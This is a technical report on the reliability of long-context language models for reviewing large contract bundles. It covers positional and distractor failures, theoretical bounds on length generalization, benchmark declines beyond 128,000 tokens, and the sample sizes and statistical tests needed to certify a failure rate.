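| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 |

Three of the four assistants stayed within 6 points of their accuracy at the end with worked solutions, but all four dropped with unanswered problems at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Length made little difference, since the drops already ranged from 20 to 56 points at 8,000 tokens.

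### Did the models know which problem to solve?

If an arithmetic problem takes about 100 tokens, a 64,000-token prompt has room for about 640 unanswered problems, and the model is supposed to answer only one. The method description in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* doesn't explain how the prompt marks that problem. The prompt must mark it somehow, because no model could pick the right problem 82% of the time by luck. But the marking may be easier to miss when the problem is in the middle of the prompt than when it is at the end.

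Some other results suggest that this was a large part of the difficulty. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues repeated the target in the middle of 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems, Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%. The target was still in the middle, but it was now the only problem that appeared twice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose only from 68% to 72%, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

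Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem was placed there. Zhang, Huang and colleagues regard this as consistent with a positional cause, but the repetition also makes it clear which problem to solve. They acknowledge that their evidence can't fully separate sensitivity to position from distraction by similar questions.

Models can also get confused when the target question's position doesn't change. In tests with multiple-choice science questions, three older models lost 28 to 46 points when unanswered problems came before the target, even though the target was still at the very end. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) likewise reports cases of a model answering one of the example questions in its prompt instead of the target.

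The firm can put its own question at the end of the prompt, and a bundle of contracts contains few competing questions, so MiMo-v2-Flash's score of 8% is a poor guide to how often an assistant will misread a contract. A more realistic worry is that the assistant will confuse similar clauses. Liu tested a similar case by filling prompts with sentences in the same form as the needle. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

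Much of that fall came from sentences that gave the same key a different value. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, the question has no single right answer, so a response marked wrong isn't necessarily a reading error. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such conflicts, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time. Contract bundles often contain conflicting figures too, but the amendments normally make clear which one applies, whereas Liu's test gave the model no rule for choosing.

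### Longer inputs, shorter reasoning

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested whether irrelevant text changes that reasoning. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a mathematics problem, introduced the plays as "Old data" and marked where they ended. The problem came last, so the models had little reason to doubt what they should answer. These are the results on 400 olympiad problems:

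| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

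Every model reasoned less and solved fewer problems. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each on Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, the losses fell mainly on medium and hard problems. A test made up of easy questions would therefore not reveal the decline. An affected assistant might still identify the governing law correctly but get the combined effect of six amendments wrong.

The models mostly cut back on checking. In traces from Qwen3-32B on another set of mathematics problems, the first candidate answer came only 12.4% earlier with Shakespeare as filler, but the reasoning after that answer was 36.1% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. The earlier reasoning was the same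 in both cases, so the filler made the model more likely to stop.

Telling a model to check its work helped only partly. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning that Gemma had produced with Shakespeare's plays in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they were removed. Asking for maximum effort at the outset raised the accuracy of Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B by a few points but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning a smaller model on prompts with irrelevant text restored its reasoning to almost full length, but the model was still less accurate with such text than without it.

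Unfamiliar distances probably aren't the cause, because the parts of each problem were as close together as in a short prompt. The models may have learned to respond more briefly when a prompt is long, or the extra text may have disturbed their attention in some other way. Rodionov and colleagues don't identify a mechanism.

### Retrieval over longer inputs

Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, keeping the needle and the question fixed while adding text. Performance fell as inputs grew, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The firm should expect such differences in wording, because a clause that never uses the phrase "change of control" may still let a customer terminate if "beneficial ownership" passes to a competitor. Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable,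 but they did publish their code.

A single distractor also lowered performance, and four lowered it further. The models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, so a needle test built from jumbled sentences may be easier than one built from coherent documents such as contracts.

The study's most practical comparison used 306 questions about past conversations. The models received either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. All the models did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the full history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Models given the full history also had to find the evidence, so the comparison can't show whether they did worse because of its position, the amount of text to search or weaker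 reasoning.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on up to 512,000 tokens. Eliav generated a reference book describing 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked for individual facts from slices of increasing length. Recall stayed almost perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply, by an amount that depended on the layout. At 128,000 tokens, one of the five models in the study had scores up to 48 points apart depending on whether the same facts were set out as bullet points, plain lines, prose or tables. A bundle that mixes clauses with price tables could therefore contain some layouts that a given assistant reads well and others that it reads badly.

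The models never invented a fact in 5,760 questions about things the book didn't mention. Near their own limits, they refused to answer instead, and refusal rates rose from zero to between 79% and 90%. This failure is relatively safe because a lawyer can see a refusal. But Eliav asked about entities by name, which gives a model a cue that something is missing if it can't find them. A model that overlooks one of four termination clauses has no such cue.

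### The case that newer models have overcome the problem

Much of the alarming evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or from models that their developers have since replaced. The replacements are often much better. When problems were placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 34 points, whereas the newer GLM-5.1 lost none. MiMo's loss shrank from 88 points to 32. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points on olympiad problems placed after Shakespeare text, and none on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The remaining large drops occur mainly when the prompt is full of rival questions, which a sensible user would avoid.

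Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, provide the best support for this view. They put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them, even with reasoning turned off. On a harder set of exam questions, a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 nearly as stable as GPT-5.5. Mythos 5's GraphWalks results also support this view for simple lookups at a million tokens. A firm using a leading model therefore has good reason to expect that irrelevant text alone will lower the model's average accuracy only slightly, at least at moderate lengths.

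Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked each question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without. With the words, some questions became harder for a model and others easier, and these changes largely cancelled out in the averages. On the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions, GPT-5.5's score fell by an average of 12.2 points, after a correction for random variation. The corresponding drop for GPT-5.4 on the exam questions was 26.2 points. Different models did worse on different questions, so a tester couldn't predict the failures from the questions alone.

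The firm needs a stable average to make a claim about the failure rate over many bundles, but that average is less help with an individual bundle. An assistant that answers correctly about the master agreement on its own may answer incorrectly when 300 pages of schedules are placed in front of it.

The stronger objection is that 10,000 tokens is a fortieth the length of the firm's bundles. Most of the controlled reasoning experiments stop at 64,000 tokens or earlier, and the tests that go further mostly ask for single facts or links. None gives a model the same hard contract question at both 60,000 and 400,000 tokens. They also don't cover leading models released since August 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon, which may be better still.

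### Which failures could come from unseen positions?

Many of these failures occurred at lengths that must have been common in the models' training. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, report that GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions requiring several facts fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as inputs grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The design is weak, because the 256-token extract kept for each question may have omitted one of the necessary facts. But positions missing from training can't have caused the drop, because the model has a million-token window. The confusion among arithmetic problems at 8,000 tokens and the flipped answers at 10,000 also happened well inside the window. Llama 3.1 8B's losses at 30,000 tokens were well within its trained length of 128,000, although longer distances may have been rare in its training.

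Unseen positions are a more plausible cause of failure when a test exceeds a model's known trained length. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which generates text by a different process from most assistants and has a trained length of about 2,000 tokens. With YaRN, it answered every question correctly at 4,000 tokens, wherever the evidence was. From 8,000 tokens it began to fail, mostly when the evidence was far from the answer. Hong and colleagues used YaRN to extend Qwen models from about 33,000 tokens to 131,000, so unseen positions may have contributed to their losses at the longest inputs. In both cases, the amount of text to search also grew.

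Eliav's results are harder to classify, because the developers haven't said how much long text they used to train Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fall beyond 128,000 tokens could come from unfamiliar positions, or from thousands more entries that resemble the right one. Layouts other than plain text also used 22% to 37% more tokens for the same facts, which could have brought a model closer to its limit.

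The firm can look for the failures that occur well inside the context window by adding schedules to a short agreement and asking the same hard questions again.

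## Can results at tested lengths be extended to longer documents?

The law firm has good results on documents of up to 128,000 tokens and would like to use them as evidence of reliability at 400,000. By themselves, those results can't guarantee anything about longer documents. Suppose one machine accepts every string of symbols, while another accepts strings of up to 128,000 symbols and rejects anything longer. A tester could try both machines on every string of up to 128,000 symbols and find no difference. An assistant would behave much like the second machine if its software silently dropped everything after the first 128,000 tokens.

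Both machines are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads a string, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The first machine accepts every string, which takes one state. The second, with *c* states, can count symbols and reject only strings of *c* − 1 or more, so it agrees with the first on every string of up to *c* − 2 symbols.

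### How long do the examples have to be?

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, use "length complexity" to mean the input length needed to tell such systems apart. For a given set of systems, it is the smallest *N* such that any two systems that differ at all differ on some input of *N* symbols or fewer. A learner that sees the correct output for every input up to that length will find that only one system in the set fits. If the examples are all shorter, more than one system may fit, and even a perfect learner would have to guess between them.

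Examples of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish any two automata that have at most *c* states and accept different strings. For two-state automata, this limit is two symbols, and some pairs need all of it. One automaton might accept every string with an even number of symbols, and another only the empty string. Both accept the empty string and reject single symbols, so they first differ on strings of two symbols.

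The formula is useful only if you know the number of states, and even a small memory allows many. A machine with 20 bits of memory can be in 1,048,576 states, so the formula gives a length of about 2.1 million symbols.

Chen and colleagues prove that there is no such formula for context-free grammars, which allow phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind, much as a contract may put an exception inside another exception. Some length is sufficient for grammars of any given size, but no program can take the size and always return a sufficient length. If one could, another program could decide whether two grammars allow the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this in general.

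### The bounds for transformers

Most AI assistants run on transformers, models built from layers of attention. Chen and colleagues also found computable bounds for some simple programs that resemble transformers with one or two layers. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed that no computable bound exists for two-layer transformers in general. Their result applies to an idealised model that rounds its numbers everywhere except inside attention.

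The proof turns equations into programs that such a transformer can run. Each program accepts a string only if the counts of each symbol in it solve the equations. For *x* + *y* = *z*, an accepted string has as many z's as x's and y's together. If the equations have no solution, the program rejects every string. A computable bound would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given set of such equations has a solution in whole numbers, which is known to be impossible.

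The smallest solution can also be very large. For the equation *x*² − 61*y*² = 1, the smallest solution in positive whole numbers has *x* = 1,766,319,049. A tester who tried the corresponding program on every string of up to a billion symbols would see it reject them all, and might reasonably conclude that it rejects every string.

This is consistent with the earlier bounds. The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues studied can't use a constant in some comparisons, such as "at most four more opening brackets than closing ones", and Yang and colleagues prove that this restriction makes the programs weaker.

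Real computers round their numbers inside attention too. For transformers that do this, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound on how long the test examples need to be, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model, and in the worst case examples that long are necessary. For example, a model that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^*p* copies of the letter *a* needs about *p* bits to store that threshold, and each extra bit doubles the threshold. With 17 bits the threshold is 131,072, so on every shorter string the model behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

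### Bounds that allow some errors

These results concern perfect agreement, whereas the firm is willing to accept a failure rate of 2%. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, come closer to the firm's problem. They prove that if a learned model disagrees with the correct one on at most a share ε of random strings up to a sufficient length *K*, it disagrees on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. For an alphabet of *s* symbols, that length is

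> *K* = *s* × (*C* + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2*C* ln(1/ε)))

Here *C* limits how many steps a disagreement between the two models can take to appear. The proof tracks the models with an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Each random symbol has at least a one in *s* chance of moving the automaton to a new state, so after enough symbols it has almost certainly reached a state it will not leave. With two symbols, *C* = 100 and ε = 1%, *K* is about 271. A model that is wrong on at most 1% of random strings up to that length is wrong on less than 3% at any greater length.

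The same theory relates the length of the examples to the number needed. If the examples are shorter than *C* symbols, no number of them is enough for a guarantee. With an alphabet of two symbols and *C* = 20, the theory guarantees only that about one random string in a million reaches a final state by the 20th symbol. By the 40th, more than half do. Henry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small transformers and tested them on strings five times as long as the training examples. For the same total amount of training text, fewer but longer examples could work much better.

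The firm can't put its own numbers into the formula because, according to Henry and colleagues, the constants are too large to give realistic figures for actual models. Their theory also omits position encodings, so it does not cover one of the main reasons a model might fail at 400,000 tokens. And a contract bundle is very different from a random string, in which every symbol soon turns up, because a bundle may contain a single decisive amendment on page 900.

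Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, also allow small errors, but their proof uses an idea that is easier to use. For any long input, they construct a short one on which the learned model and the correct model each give nearly the same output as on the long one. If the two models nearly agree on the short input, they must also nearly agree on the long one. The bounds cover idealised transformers with one or two layers, and they grow quickly. In one term of the single-layer bound, halving the permitted error quadruples the required length, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64.

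### What the theorems mean for certification

The theorem about two-layer transformers shows that no general method can calculate, from a model's size, how long the test inputs must get before perfect results on them guarantee perfect results at every length. The firm doesn't need such a method, because its assistant accepts a limited number of tokens, and its claim stops at 400,000 tokens and allows for some failures. The theorems don't prevent the firm from testing the assistant on a sample of 400,000-token bundles and calculating an upper limit on its failure rate.

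The theorems show that even a perfect record on every possible document of up to 128,000 tokens would not, without some further assumption, establish anything about documents even one token longer. The firm has much less evidence than that, since it has checked only a sample of documents. However, the worst cases in the proofs are specially constructed programs, and the proofs do not show that contract assistants behave like them. Finding out whether they do requires measurement.

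### What happened to 26 models beyond 128,000 tokens

Huang and colleagues built the ATLAS benchmark partly to find out how well scores at moderate lengths predict scores at longer ones. They ran most of its tasks at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. They gave each of 26 models one overall score for the range up to 128,000 tokens and another for the whole range. On average, the second score was 24.3% lower than the first. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with its reasoning mode off.

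Each score is an average over a range of lengths, so these percentages do not compare performance at 128,000 tokens with performance at a million. Each interval is weighted by the number of tokens it spans. In the score for the whole range, lengths up to 128,000 tokens get about 12% of the weight, and lengths from 512,000 to a million get half.

The overall score also combines three groups of tasks, and Huang and colleagues could not vary the length of the documents in one of them. That group's results are the same in both scores, which makes the overall loss look smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 33% and 35% on the two groups whose document length did vary, but only 26% overall.

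Extending the range changed the rank of 20 of the 26 models, and seven moved by at least two places. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were almost level up to 128,000 tokens, with scores of 73.7 and 73.4. Over the whole range they scored 58.2 and 63.2, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth. Some of the smaller moves are less meaningful because the models' scores were so close. GLM-5 with reasoning dropped two places, but it started in a group of four models whose scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

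Someone choosing between models could still learn a lot from the shorter tests. The ranking at 128,000 tokens alone has a correlation of 0.977 with the ranking over all lengths, where 1 would mean an identical order. But a ranking can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail on longer documents. If every model lost 30 points beyond 128,000 tokens, the ranking would stay the same.

The losses also varied a lot by task. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 over the whole range on a task that involves learning to label items from examples in the prompt. But its score fell from 88 to 47 on retrieval and from 75 to 31 on finding the passages that answer a question. Models generally lost most on these two tasks, which are the closest in ATLAS to finding termination clauses.

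### Which of these losses come from truncation?

Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of inputs that didn't fit, so some models lost points on text they never received. The team acknowledges that results beyond 128,000 tokens combine the effect of these cuts with weakness on long inputs.

If a model with a 200,000-token window gets a 400,000-token document, truncation removes half of the text. A clause that could be anywhere in the document has an even chance of being kept. If a question needs three clauses from unrelated places, even a model that reads perfectly can answer it properly only about one time in eight.

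Truncation would also hurt some tasks much more than others. A model that learns labels from hundreds of examples may do just as well with half of them, because the rest illustrate the same labels, but a model that needs one particular passage can't find it if it was cut. GLM-5's loss was 80.6% on finding passages and practically zero on learning from examples. Huang and colleagues take this kind of contrast as a sign that length affects abilities differently, but a context window that was too small would also produce it.

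How far each score fell is also a clue to whether truncation caused the decline. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. A model that had received only a small fraction of the longest inputs would probably have lost far more, so most of their decline is likely to be genuine. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 66.4 to 54.4. Truncation could account for much of both drops, but to find out how much, a tester would have to record how many tokens each model received and leave out the inputs that didn't fit.

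Whether the assistant overlooked a clause or never received it makes no difference to the client, but it matters when extending a reliability claim to longer documents. If the firm knows the size of the assistant's context window and what its software does to long inputs, it can predict exactly when truncation will begin, but it has no comparable way to look up where other failures begin.

### A case where prediction worked

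Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, provide some of the best evidence that results at short lengths can predict longer ones. They tested 12 versions of Llama 2 with windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using 65,500 questions in arithmetic, common sense and translation. To lengthen the prompts, they added up to 511 worked examples of the same kind of task. Then they fitted a formula which, apart from two scaling constants, is

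> performance = (1 − e^(−*A* × *C*^α)) × (1 − e^(−*B* × *n*^β)) × penalty

In this formula, *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *n* is the length of the prompt. The fit determines *A*, *B*, α and β. The penalty sharply lowers the prediction once the prompt exceeds the model's context window.

To test the formula, Montgomery and colleagues refitted it without the prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, then used it to predict performance on those prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common sense and 0.006 for translation.

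Those errors are small, but performance on this task was easy to predict. The added text was meant to help, and most of the improvement came from the first few examples. Performance soon levelled off, so a forecast of no further change might have been nearly as accurate. The formula also can't represent a gradual decline within the context window, because its length term only rises. Applied to contracts, it would predict that a longer bundle never makes the assistant perform worse as long as the bundle fits in the window.

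The same models performed very differently on RULER, where much of the added text is filler. The score of the 7-billion-parameter version with a 128,000-token window fell from 77.6% at 4,000 tokens to 12.9% at 128,000, and that of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 81.9% to 16.3%. So a formula that works when the added text consists of useful examples can't be relied on to predict results when it consists of irrelevant schedules.

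Even the better predictions may not be precise enough for the firm. If a formula predicted a failure rate of 1% at 400,000 tokens and was off by 1.7 percentage points, the true rate could be 2.7%, which exceeds the firm's limit. A curve fitted to average scores can be accurate by ordinary standards but still too imprecise to support a claim about rare failures.

### Gradual and abrupt decline

In ATLAS, most models' scores fell at a fairly steady rate with each doubling of length up to 128,000 tokens, which is also where the firm's tests stop. Beyond that length, some models' scores kept falling gradually, while others dropped abruptly.

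Suppose the firm measures success rates of 99.0%, 98.7%, 98.4% and 98.1% at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The rate falls by 0.3 points with each doubling, and going from 128,000 to 400,000 tokens takes about 1.6 doublings, so extending the trend gives 97.6% at 400,000. That would be a 2.4% failure rate, slightly above the 2% limit. But an assistant whose success rate collapses at 200,000 tokens could have produced the same four results, and fitting the line more carefully would not reveal the collapse.

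Truncation doesn't cause all the abrupt drops, so the firm can't rule them out by checking that a document fits in the window. Trinity Large's needle score collapsed between 512,000 tokens and a million. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) report what they call a performance cliff in GPT-5 mini beyond 100,000 tokens, well within the model's 272,000-token window. They planted invented facts in the novels of Honoré de Balzac and tested each model at ten lengths, from a tenth of its window to the whole of it.

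GPT-5 mini correctly answered 96.4% of the questions about explicitly stated facts when averaged over all ten lengths, but 89.0% at 272,000 tokens. Each length had the same number of tests, so the average for the other nine was about 97.2%, or about 8 points higher than at 272,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such decline and scored 99.0% at a million tokens.

The instructions in the prompt made a large difference. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told GPT-5 mini not to make anything up and to say if the text didn't mention the answer, its score at full length fell to 72.0%, compared with an average of about 92.3% at the other nine lengths. The drop at full length therefore grew to about 20 points. The stricter wording reduced invented answers, but it also led the model to refuse questions it could have answered. A law firm may well use similar wording. If it added that wording after testing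 the assistant on short documents, it could make the results on long documents much worse without noticing a comparable change on short ones.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter inputs by summarising parts of the novels, which changed the text as well as the number of tokens. They also used GPT-5 mini to grade the answers, although a human grader agreed with it on 59 of 60.

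Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also found that, at full length, GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, and none when they clustered around the middle. They calculate that chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. But their calculation treats the ten answers as independent, and the model gave all ten in a single response, so one mistake affecting the whole response could explain the zero. Even so, the result is another reason to test bundles with the key clauses in the middle.

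### Stating the assumptions

A claim about 400,000-token bundles that relies on shorter ones needs to state what has to stay the same, or how much worse things may get. These are the main assumptions for the firm, with a way to check each:

| Assumption | How the firm could check it |
|---|---|
| The model receives the whole bundle | Compare the token count the provider reports with the firm's own, and ask about facts planted throughout the bundle |
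| The model, prompt and settings are those the firm tested | Record them with every result, and repeat the tests after any change |
| The assistant handles positions up to 400,000 | Ask the same questions with the relevant clauses at the start, middle and end of a 400,000-token bundle |
| Additional irrelevant text causes few extra mistakes | Add schedules to a shorter bundle without changing the right answer, and compare the answers |
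| Long bundles need no more information to be combined | Count the relevant clauses and amendments in incoming bundles, and compare them with the tested ones |
| Performance does not drop abruptly between the tested lengths | Test at several lengths between 128,000 and 400,000 tokens, and somewhat beyond |

The fifth assumption is probably the least realistic. A client's file usually reaches 400,000 tokens because the parties kept amending their agreement, not because someone added irrelevant paper to a short contract. Tests on shorter bundles with just as many amendments would show whether the assistant can combine that many changes, but not whether it can do so when they are spread over 400,000 tokens.

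Checking the fourth assumption can produce an actual number. The firm takes bundles that lawyers have already reviewed, adds schedules that contain no change-of-control clauses, and runs the assistant on both versions. Every failure on a longer version is either a case that the assistant also got wrong in the shorter one or a case that went wrong only after the firm added the text. This gives a simple inequality:

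> failure rate on the longer versions ≤ failure rate on the shorter versions + share that the added text turned from right to wrong

If the firm can show that the first rate is at most 0.8% and the second share at most 1.2%, the total is at most 2%. Having 97.5% confidence in each part gives at least 95% confidence in the total. The sum is a conservative estimate, because added text may also turn some wrong answers right.

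The comparison saves lawyers a lot of reading. They have to review the original bundles, but they don't have to search the added schedules for clauses if the firm takes those schedules from files they have already checked. If the assistant names the same clauses with the same terms in both versions, and its answer for the shorter version is right, then its answer for the longer one is right too. Lawyers only need to look more closely at the answers that differ.

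This uses the idea behind the proof by Izzo and colleagues, that a long input may behave like a shorter one. The proof constructs the shorter input for an idealised transformer. The firm has to find out by experiment whether its assistant treats the two versions alike, and the result applies only to long bundles that resemble the ones it made. An extended claim might therefore read:

The assistant fails on at most 0.8% of supply-agreement bundles of up to 128,000 tokens. Adding unrelated schedules to bring these bundles to 400,000 tokens makes it fail on at most another 1.2%. Applying these limits to incoming bundles of 400,000 tokens assumes that they contain no more relevant clauses and amendments than the tested bundles, that these appear in similar positions, and that the assistant receives each bundle in full.

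The firm can't get the second figure, or do the checks on position and abrupt drops, without running the assistant at 400,000 tokens. Shorter documents can still expose problems unrelated to length and reduce how much lawyers have to read.

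## How many long documents must be tested to support a stated failure rate?

Suppose the law firm runs its assistant on 50 bundles of 400,000 tokens and finds no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be well above zero, because an assistant that fails on 5% of bundles has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake. At a failure rate of 5.8%, that chance drops to 5%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5.8%.

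### The exact binomial bound

If the assistant fails on a share *p* of bundles, and each bundle is an independent random draw, it gets *n* of them right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit after *n* bundles without a failure:

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If *n* documents are tested without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. The firm needs 299 clean results for a limit below 1%, a figure Kaur (2026) also gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives 2,995 for a limit below 0.1%. The firm's own target of 2% requires 149.

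If some bundles fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. A firm planning a test also needs to know how likely a good assistant is to pass, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate from the same formula. These are the figures for a 2% limit:

| Failures allowed | Bundles needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
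|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |

The 149-bundle test requires the fewest bundles, but an assistant with a quarter of the failure rate the firm allows would fail it more often than not. The same assistant would pass the 386-bundle test 87% of the time.

The firm has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 149 bundles, finds one failure, and adds 87 more to reach the 236 in the next row. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 2% now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it more.

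A tester who wants to check results along the way needs a method designed for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, give a formal definition of such a method. It tests items one at a time and keeps updating an interval for the model's average error, until the interval is as narrow as the user asked for. The method is (*n*, ε, δ)-certified if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops before testing *n* items and every interval it produces contains the true value. Here ε is the permitted estimation error. The "test sample complexity" is the smallest *n* that any such method can achieve, and it grows in proportion to

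> (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

Halving the permitted error therefore roughly quadruples the number of items. Repeated checking adds the ln ln term, which grows very slowly.

*Cer-Eval* also includes an algorithm that groups similar items and tests more of them where results vary most. It needed 20% to 40% fewer test items in evaluations of GPT-4o on three benchmarks. But the formula allows for any error rate, which is the hardest case. Estimating a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 documents, whereas the firm only wants to show that a rare failure occurs less than 2% of the time.

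The usual error bars are unsuitable for samples this small. Zhang and colleagues report that two of their models each solved 46 of 50 arithmetic problems without filler. The exact 95% interval for that score runs from about 81% to 98%, while the usual formula, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, gives 84% to 100%. For a score of 50 out of 50, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the test had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

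### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean no drop

Suppose the assistant gets 50 of 50 short bundles right and 45 of 50 long ones. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5.6% of the time (*p* = 0.056 on Fisher's exact test). Because this is above the usual 5% threshold, the firm could report "no significant drop".

Although the data show no significant drop, they are strong evidence that the assistant misses the firm's 2% target. It failed on 10% of the long bundles, and the exact confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. The choice of test can also change whether a drop counts as significant. Zhang and colleagues report a *p* of 0.028 for a fall from 100% to 90% on 50 science questions, which is the value for a one-sided test that considers only drops.

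*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that compressed models work as well as the originals, notes that a non-significant result often means only that the sample was too small to detect a difference. A firm that wanted to report no drop in performance could make a non-significant result more likely by testing fewer bundles.

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes the test for comparing two models, and the firm can use it to compare two lengths. The test assumes that performance on long bundles is worse by at least a stated margin, and the firm needs enough data to reject that assumption, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass. The margin is the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires testers to fix it before they see the data.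 Otherwise, a firm that observed a 10-point drop could decide that 15 points was acceptable.

This test needs far fewer bundles if the assistant gets the same ones in short and long form. Some bundles are hard at any length, and a failure in both forms doesn't affect the measured difference between them. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of bundles in each form, and 8% fail in both. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, the firm needs about 620 pairs. If it used different bundles for each length, it would need about 2,800 at each.

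*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar improvement in comparisons between models on 164 programming problems. Pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

The firm's extended claim allowed a failure rate of 0.8% on short bundles and another 1.2% for mistakes caused by added text, each with 97.5% confidence. Supporting that claim takes 460 short bundles if the assistant makes no mistakes, and 306 of those must also be tested in a long version. A direct test at 400,000 tokens needs 149 bundles. Paired testing therefore makes sense mainly when lawyers have already reviewed the short bundles for other reasons.

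### Questions and runs that share a document

So far, each test result has come from a different bundle. A firm might instead ask ten questions about each of 30 bundles and count 300 results. But a badly scanned schedule or an unusual drafting style can cause several wrong answers about the same bundle, so the results aren't independent. If *m* is the number of questions per document and *r* the correlation between results on the same document, then

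> effective number of questions = total questions / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 300 questions carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3.6% rather than 1%.

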